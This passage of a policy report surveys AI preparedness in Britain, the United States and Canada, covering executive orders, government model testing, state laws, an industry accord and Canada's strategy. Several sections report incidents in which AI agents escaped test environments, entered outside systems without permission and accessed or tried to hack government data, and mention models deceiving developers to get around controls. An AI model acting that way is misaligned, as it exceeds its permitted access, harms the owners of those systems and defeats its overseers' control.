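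Clifford's career raises the same problem. In 2023 Clifford was the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, and gave evidence on it to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). By September 2026 Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Britain has few people who understand frontier AI, and the companies want to hire them too. As long as AISI relies on goodwill for access, the government particularly needs to show that its judgements don't depend on that goodwill.

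## United States: government testing of models by agreement with developers

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government is better placed than the British government to bind them by law, but it has mostly preferred agreements. Since June 2026, it has invited companies, under an executive order, to show their strongest models to federal testers before release. The terms were still secret in mid-October. Officials have also pressed individual companies to restrict or suspend models. The binding rules for frontier developers come from California and New York, and President Donald Trump has tried to override such state laws.

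The federal government's reliance on executive orders explains much of this pattern. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. A president can sign one in a day, and a successor can revoke it as quickly. But it cannot impose duties on private companies unless Congress has passed a law giving the president that power.

### The revocation and the AI Action Plan

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the Commerce Department, disclose who held the weights and hand over the results of its safety tests. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued his next AI order, whose title describes the new aim, *Removing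 Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

Most of the some 90 recommendations in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 concerned faster construction of data centres, fewer rules and exports of American AI. But the plan gave a testing centre in the Commerce Department the job of evaluating frontier models, in partnership with developers, for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing therefore continued under the new president, but with a narrower purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes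 making models follow human values, to AI security, which means protection from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

### How Mythos changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similarly capable tools. OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

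The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

Even so, the model gave the administration two problems. Other developers would probably reach the same level within months, which left hospitals, banks and utilities little time to repair their systems. Private companies were also deciding who could start repairs first. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the June order as an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defences as models like Mythos exposed their weaknesses. The order supports that reading, because its threshold depends only on hacking ability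 and it lets officials help choose early users.

Trump nearly signed a stricter version of the order in May. Several companies had planned to send executives to a signing on 21 May, but Trump called it off, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). The May draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, allows a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Politico called this the AI industry's "latest victory" over heavier oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

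The administration presents the order as a continuation of its earlier policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists it after the revocation and the Action Plan as part of one programme. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw the order as a retreat. According to the Eastern Mirror, he said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" and called parts of the order a rehash of Biden's. Some of the tasks are similar, as the Congressional Research Service also found, but Trump's order, unlike Biden's, does not require companies to report.

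### What Order 14409 does

Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a new model can go through five steps.

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark, a set of tests whose contents stay secret.
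3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether it crosses the threshold. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency (CISA) and others.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
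5. The developer and officials choose those partners together. They might include banks or power companies, which could use the model to strengthen their own systems.

Participation is voluntary for developers throughout. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The order sets deadlines only for agencies.

Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on the tests, and stops foreign governments from using the questions to learn which weaknesses American officials know about. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible. The NSA could set it so high that no model qualifies, or so low that ordinary coding assistants do, and neither Congress's public committees nor rival companies could easily object.

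The design also leaves three gaps. The threshold measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer only a week. The period is counted back from release to partners, so it never begins for a model that a company keeps for internal use. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped during testing and development, the period the order covers least. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers may decline to take part, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

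The most practical part may be the clearinghouse for software flaws. AI can find weaknesses in widely used programs faster than people can repair them, and several teams may scan the same program without knowing of each other's work. The order required the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the scanning, confirms which flaws are real, decides which to fix first and distributes the patches. None of this requires judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, so companies have less reason to resist. The Treasury had until 2 July, and the White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July. Its funding is less certain, because the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for the 2027 financial year.

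Other provisions told agencies to strengthen their own networks within 30 days, to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, and to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to work with industry on the security of data centres. The government therefore wants to buy the same models it offers to examine. This gives it a strong reason to want reliable models, but also a reason to avoid conflict with the companies that supply them.

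### The unpublished framework

Officials still had to turn the order's outline into terms that companies could accept. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that officials would meet industry partners the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Protect Democracy, a campaign group, had requested information about the framework and sued in September to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The text was still unpublished on 13 October.

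The classified benchmark explains some of this secrecy. Published thresholds might show attackers which abilities the NSA fears most, and the order promises companies confidentiality. Neither reason applies to the ordinary terms of a voluntary scheme, such as who may join, how long a review takes, and what happens if a company disagrees with the result. Officials could publish these terms while keeping the tests secret.

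The public can best judge how the system works by what officials have done. In July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could use the newest models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not provide approvals for AI releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, treated the report as a shift of power from the companies to the state. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had taken an even stronger step with Anthropic, requiring it to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

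Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his Lawfare article (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). He could be right even if officials deny that they approve releases. Section 3(c) says only that Section 3 creates no power to license. It does not stop officials from asking a company to wait, or from using other powers if the company refuses. The government also buys AI and decides on export licences, which gives companies a reason to comply with White House requests. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly called the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

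The evidence does not yet show a full licensing system. It is not publicly known whether every leading developer submits its models, or whether any company has released one against official advice and with what consequences. A handful of interventions could be emergency measures, but they have lacked the usual protections of a formal licence, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

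Legal critics have attacked the order from opposite sides. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it provides a basis for workable regulation but should have been mandatory. These complaints are compatible, because a statute could both strengthen officials' right to see models and limit what they may demand. Without strong formal powers, a government that takes a danger seriously will tend to use informal ones. Some executives seem to have reached the same conclusion. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a June Politico report that AI leaders who had backed Trump's deregulation considered the improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed.

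Conner also asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models, so such a restriction could end that access in the weeks when its tests are most useful. The United States has no comparable need for other countries' models. It depends on other countries mainly for hardware, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips its developers use.

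### The September order and accord

Trump signed two documents on 29 September, after incidents that summer in which AI models reached systems outside their test environments. The documents are easy to confuse because both use his new name for AI, "super intelligence".

The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the work of the executive branch, according to the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must make the change as far as the law permits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. Until Congress acts, the existing statutory definition of AI applies under the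 new name. Neither the change of name nor the call for a new definition gives an agency any power over a developer. By the afternoon of the day after the order, NIST, the federal standards agency, had retitled a topic page it created in 2017 *Super intelligence* (2017).

The other document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

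1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
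4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and gives no government body a role in the audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The vice president likewise said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

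The accord is better designed than Order 14409 in one respect, because it covers training and internal testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord's weak point is how companies respond to warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but no one had both the authority and the will to act on it. A board committee might have both, but the accord leaves each company to appoint its own.

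The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may provide one legal route to enforcement, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that advertised its outside audits and never held them could face a case. This route would not cover a company that held the audit and ignored the findings, because its claim to have held the audit would be true.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* adds that they report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. A single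 coordinating group could help because the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department share the work. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's civilian model testers work.

### The testing body and its three names

The government's testers began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not include every frontier developer.

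In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate was to serve as the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models. It was also to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Defending these companies abroad may make it harder for CAISI to criticise them when it tests their models. Britain's institute also shifted its focus from safety to security that year, but it has no duty to guard companies against foreign rules.

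After the September order, the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget has been modest. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 to establish it, less than a tenth of what Britain's institute gained in the October 2026 Budget alone. Order 14409 gave the government more testing work but no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have or which would do the technical work on the benchmark.

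The centre also has a weak role in that work. According to BGR's comparison, the signed order adds the commerce secretary to the May draft's list of officials to consult, but the NSA's director still makes the decision. Giving the NSA that decision is defensible for a cyber threshold, because it knows more about offensive hacking than a standards agency does. It would be harder to defend for biology or loss of control, where the civilian centre has worked with developers and the NSA has no obvious advantage.

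On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story, which PBS News ran as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), relied on unnamed sources and described concerns about the centre's independence. The problem is the informality rather than the reporting itself, since a president's staff have good reason to want test results quickly and British testers also report to ministers. A published reporting line would let Congress see who receives a result and who can change it. Without one, developers with friends in the White House might hope to soften findings, and others might hesitate to share their models at all.

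### Binding law in California and New York

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but two states have. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply mainly to large developers. They require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law requires a licence or a government test before release.

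| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Who oversees them | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

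The main duties in California's law apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which federal policy largely leaves to the companies. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

Its reporting duty is narrow. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A model escape like the one at OpenAI in July, which injured nobody, might not have to be reported.

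The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The laws have more force through publicity and the courts, because the attorney general, investors and staff can hold a company to the safety plan it publishes. Most leading developers are based in California or sell there, so the state's rules affect how they work everywhere.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to remove them at the federal level. In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also directed presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would override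 state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

A single national standard would suit the technology better than fifty state ones, because a model released in one state is available in all of them. The case for overriding state laws is strongest if Congress replaces them with federal rules. Members have proposed bills that would require tests of some models before release, and a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set out transparency and security testing for frontier models. If the federal government displaced the state laws before passing such a bill, the main binding duties on frontier developers would disappear.

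### The argument over mandatory rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, are prominent voices in the dispute. Amodei signed the September accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Basu read this as a claim that the job was done.

In November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

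The evaluators and the waiting period address the gap in Order 14409, which has little effect until a company prepares to release a model. The sixty-day wait would give testers a chance to notice a dangerous change in a model before that model helped design its successor. The power to block training is the most drastic proposal and the least developed, because officials would have to predict the dangers of a model that does not yet exist.

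Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Large developers can afford compliance staff and resident evaluators, but a start-up may be unable to, so a strict law could protect Anthropic and its biggest rivals from competition. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Agreement among such fierce competitors could reflect a real danger or a shared interest in keeping newcomers out.

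Sacks's objection applies more to some designs than to mandatory rules in general. California spares small companies by setting a revenue threshold, and Congress could do the same. The waiting period would burden the leading company most, so it would be an unusual request from a leading company whose only motive was to keep its lead. The objection is stronger against the discretionary power to block training, which a well-connected company could try to use against a rival. A company could try the same thing under the informal system, which leaves fewer records.

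The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies will keep their promises when doing so is expensive. Self-regulation is quick and draws on developers' own knowledge, but a developer that delays a launch by a month bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, including competitors who did not wait. A legal duty removes that disadvantage among American companies. It would not bind Chinese developers, which was the reason Trump gave for dropping the May draft.

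### Plans for an AI emergency and for displaced workers

The federal government has more experience with cyber emergencies than with AI ones. Under a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, the FBI responds to a major cyber incident by pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim, and the intelligence agencies explain the threat. CISA ran its first exercise with companies on AI incidents in June 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. The Action Plan then recommended adding AI to the government's standard response guides and creating a centre through which companies could share AI security warnings.

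These arrangements suit an attack by a criminal using AI better than they suit an escaped model. In an escape, the "attacker" might be an agent that an American company was testing. There would be no criminal to arrest, and the company would be both the source of the harm and the only party that understood the model. Order 14409 gives nobody the authority to make the company shut the system down, and neither the order nor the September accord requires a developer to tell the government about an escape. In September, Nextgov reported incidents of this kind: OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

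A president could improvise with the Defense Production Act or other emergency laws, and an administration that has already made Anthropic suspend a model would probably act fast. But improvisation does more harm in incident response than in the other two capacities in the CNAS scheme, because hours may matter and lawyers would still be working out what powers the government had while the agents were running. The administration's March 2026 policy framework recommended that agencies make plans with industry to mitigate potential concerns about advanced models.

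For workers, the Action Plan proposed mainly research and retraining. It called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to study the effects on jobs and plan for different scenarios. The department would also use available discretionary money to rapidly retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and states would get guidance on using existing federal funds to train workers before they are laid off. Employers can also receive favourable tax treatment for some AI training. The plan was based on the expectation that AI would mainly complement people's work, and it included no new income support.

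The government may get better information about job losses from AI before it responds to them. In November 2025 Warner and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make large employers and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. The reports would miss jobs that companies stop filling, and employers could disagree about whether AI caused a layoff. But the reports would still warn officials earlier than general unemployment figures, which show job losses without their cause. Funding the response would still be up to Congress, because an executive order can redirect retraining money but cannot create a new benefit for people whose occupations disappear.

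## Canada: a new national strategy after a failed AI law

Canada trained many of the scientists behind modern AI, but the leading developers are based elsewhere and Canadian law gives the federal government no specific powers over them. A bill that would have created some of these powers died in Parliament in January 2025. In June 2026, Mark Carney's government published a national strategy that mainly funds business use of AI and the growth of a Canadian AI industry. Canada's preparedness depends on a small safety institute and agreements with other countries, several of which it signed in autumn 2026.

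### What the early lead bought

In 2017 Canada became the first country to adopt a national AI strategy. The federal government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research organisation, to recruit scientists and support three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Each city already had a pioneer of the field: Richard Sutton in Edmonton, Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. The programme has since funded more than 150 researchers.

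That money strengthened research and talent, as intended, but it did not produce companies of the same rank. Forster (2026) notes in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* that Canadian research shaped the industry while the biggest developers grew abroad. This was happening before the strategy, as when Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered outside the country. Only about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian businesses have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany, and one international study ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy.

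The early lead matters more for preparedness than these figures suggest, because it gives Canada expertise that most governments lack. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. But Canadian researchers can examine an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees, and they have no authority over what the developer does next.

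### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as one part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote privacy law. It covered companies that designed, supplied or ran "high-impact" AI systems. A company would have had to:

1. assess whether its system was high-impact;
2. take steps to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results;
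3. monitor whether those steps worked;
4. publish a plain-language description of the system and its safeguards;
5. notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could have ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaching these duties could have reached C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. More serious offences, such as knowingly supplying a system likely to cause serious harm, could have led to prison.

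In November 2026, British MPs found ten things missing from UK law, including compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt a system. Canada's bill had versions of both, but it mainly covered systems that companies supplied or used in Canada, so it probably would not have applied to an agent that escaped from a laboratory in California.

The bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations, so companies could not tell whether the bill applied to them. It also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared five months after it was introduced. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models. A parliamentary committee then had to examine a bill whose central terms had changed. Critics also complained that the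 government had consulted too little before introducing the bill, and that the department promoting the AI industry would also enforce the rules.

The committee had not finished studying the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended all pending bills. Prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's failure, but the bill was still pending because its meaning remained unsettled after two and a half years. Officials had also expected to spend about two years writing regulations after it passed. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister after the 2025 election, did not revive it.

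Canada still has binding rules for the government's own use of AI. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, a federal department must complete an impact assessment before it uses software to make or support administrative decisions about people. It must also tell the people affected, explain the decision and give them a way to challenge it. These rules cover an immigration office that sorts applications with AI, but not a bank that uses AI to sort loan applications. Companies are subject to general privacy, human rights, consumer and criminal law, and some have signed a voluntary 2023 code on generative AI. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* finds no clear oversight authority for AI in the private sector and no specific means of enforcement. No federal law requires frontier developers to show the government their models or to report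 if one escapes.

### The June 2026 strategy

Carney published the new strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. *AI for All* argues that Canada will benefit from AI only if people use it, and that people will not trust or use AI they consider dangerous. Safety is therefore the first of its six "pillars", but largely as a means to adoption. The table sorts the main commitments by what they would primarily achieve.

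| Commitment | Money or deadline | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Preparedness |
| Work with frontier developers and allies against cyber and national security threats | None given | Preparedness |
| Track AI's effects on jobs and society | None given | Preparedness |
| New privacy and online safety laws | None given | Regulation |
| Regional programmes to spread AI among businesses | C$500 million | Adoption |
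| A health "mission", plus two health-data projects | C$200 million for the mission, C$100 million for each project | Adoption |
| Raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% | 2034 | Adoption |
| Affordable compute for smaller companies | C$700 million | Industry |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | C$500 million | Industry |
| Public supercomputer | 2031 | Industry and research |

The commitments with stated new funding total C$2.2 billion to C$2.4 billion, depending on whether the health mission includes the data projects. The safety institute receives about 2% of that. This small share is not in itself a sign of neglect, because testing a model costs far less than building a data centre. The lack of dates is a stronger sign. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) called the document "light on timelines and details", which is especially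 true of its safety work. Ministers set targets for jobs, business use and computing power, but none for testing a model or rehearsing an emergency.

The strategy mentions monitoring and reporting AI incidents but does not say who would have to report them or to whom. It names no lead agency for an AI emergency and does not discuss loss of control. If an AI agent escaped onto servers in Ontario, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security could advise the victims, and criminal law would cover a human attacker. The cabinet could also invoke the Emergencies Act, which grants it temporary powers. But the Federal Court ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably when it used the act against protesters in 2022, so ministers might hesitate while the agent spread. A specific plan that settled the legal questions in advance would prevent that delay.

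The strategy assumes that AI will create more work, but it is inconsistent about how much. One passage promises "up to" 250,000 new jobs by 2031, and another projects "over" 250,000. It also promises up to 90,000 jobs and placements, half of them through two existing schemes for students and young people. For mid-career workers, who would find a sudden loss of office work hardest, the government will "assess" current training and expand employer-led courses. A free, 90-minute national course in AI literacy is due to start in December 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month*). The course may help people use AI more safely, but it would not provide the income and new trade that a bookkeeper would need if their occupation disappeared.

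Since June the government has spent most visibly on industry. On 29 October Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. A week later, the budget proposed backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, along with money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). At the end of November the government opened its enlarged compute fund, now worth C$1 billion, to health and life science companies. Applications close on 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

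### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government founded the institute in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI and develop ways to test for and reduce them. That year's budget provided C$50 million over five years. CIFAR awards part of the money to university researchers, for example to help courts deal with AI-generated evidence, while the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The institute has also joined other countries' institutes in trial tests of AI agents. This work improves testing methods, but it is not a regular programme of frontier-model testing like Britain's.

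The June strategy provides C$50 million for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". That is less than a quarter of the £120 million Britain gave its institute in the October 2026 Budget. The Canadian institute has no legal power to demand a model from developers, and the strategy contains no promise from any developer to provide one before release.

Ottawa could instead learn from its allies. In July the institute signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada announced in *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). In October Canada reached an agreement with the United Kingdom, whose institute has the most experienced testers. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two institutes will regularly exchange information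 on frontier capabilities and new risks. Sensitive reports can be sent through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The arrangement gives Canada access to expertise it could not quickly build. It also means a warning might have to pass from a developer in California to testers in London before it reached Ottawa. The developer could deny the British testers early access or restrict what they shared, and the American government could add its own limits. Canada would have no legal remedy in any of these cases.

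The Paris call, a wider arrangement that Canada signed on 9 November, could help. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Shared results are particularly useful to a country that can run few tests of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the first list included only six governments, and the United States, China, Britain and Germany were not among them.

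### Pooling resources with Germany

Middle powers can seldom match the leading developers alone, so Carney has urged them to work together. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. Its stated aims are to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, raise capital, do joint research and agree on standards for evaluating AI. Canada wants other countries to join.

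The alliance had two main results by November. The first came in September, when the governments committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (2026) to develop what the organisation calls a new form of safe and capable AI. Bengio's idea is to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate whether another agent's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. Nobody has yet shown that this works on the strongest agents. It is still the most ambitious part of Canada's preparedness, and the governments' joint maximum is six times the new funding for the safety institute. Any country could benefit if LawZero succeeds, but if that takes ten years, the project will give Canada little protection in the meantime.

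The other result concerns Cohere, which agreed in April to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha in a deal reportedly worth US$20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The companies signed the contract in September. The merged company keeps Cohere's name and has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The German government is taking a symbolic one-euro stake with special rights, the news agency dpa reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*.

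Canada's own stake comes in stages and with conditions, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, and "keep working" with the safety institute. That last condition is the only one about safety, and it does not require the institute to test Cohere's models before release. Ottawa could easily have asked for such testing, since an investor can set contract terms that go beyond the law. The government will now gain financially when Cohere does well, which is a reason to keep any judgement of its models independent of ministers.

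### Which dependence this reduces

According to Just Security, the American government has already used an export-control directive to make Anthropic block users abroad from Mythos. If it did the same to a model that Canadian hospitals used every day, a hospital running Cohere's software in a Canadian data centre could keep using it. The hospital could also keep patient records under Canadian law. A somewhat weaker model would be adequate for routine work such as summarising notes.

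It would be less adequate for cyber defence, where the defender may need a model as strong as the attacker's. Cohere is not among the makers of the strongest models, and C$1.6 billion will not close that gap. Canada also relies on factories abroad for the main AI chips, and the American chipmaker Nvidia is among the private companies investing in Cohere alongside the government. Chips already installed in Canada would keep working through a trade dispute, but Canada might not be able to get the next generation.

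Domestic computing capacity will also cover only part of demand. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites an estimate that Canadian commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030. Proposed partnerships would supply 850 megawatts by then, or 15% of that, and the 500 megawatts in the November budget equal 9%. The government expects large foreign cloud companies to provide much of the rest and welcomes their investment. Their data centres would still be in Canada, so a court there could order one to shut down.

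The compute fund's rules are stricter. The fund pays up to 80% of eligible costs when a company rents computing power from a Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled provider, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*. A start-up with C$1 million in eligible costs could pay as little as C$200,000. An American company's data centre in Québec would not qualify, because its owner would still be subject to American law. This is a sensible test of whether a foreign government could withdraw the service, although it does not cover who made the chips.

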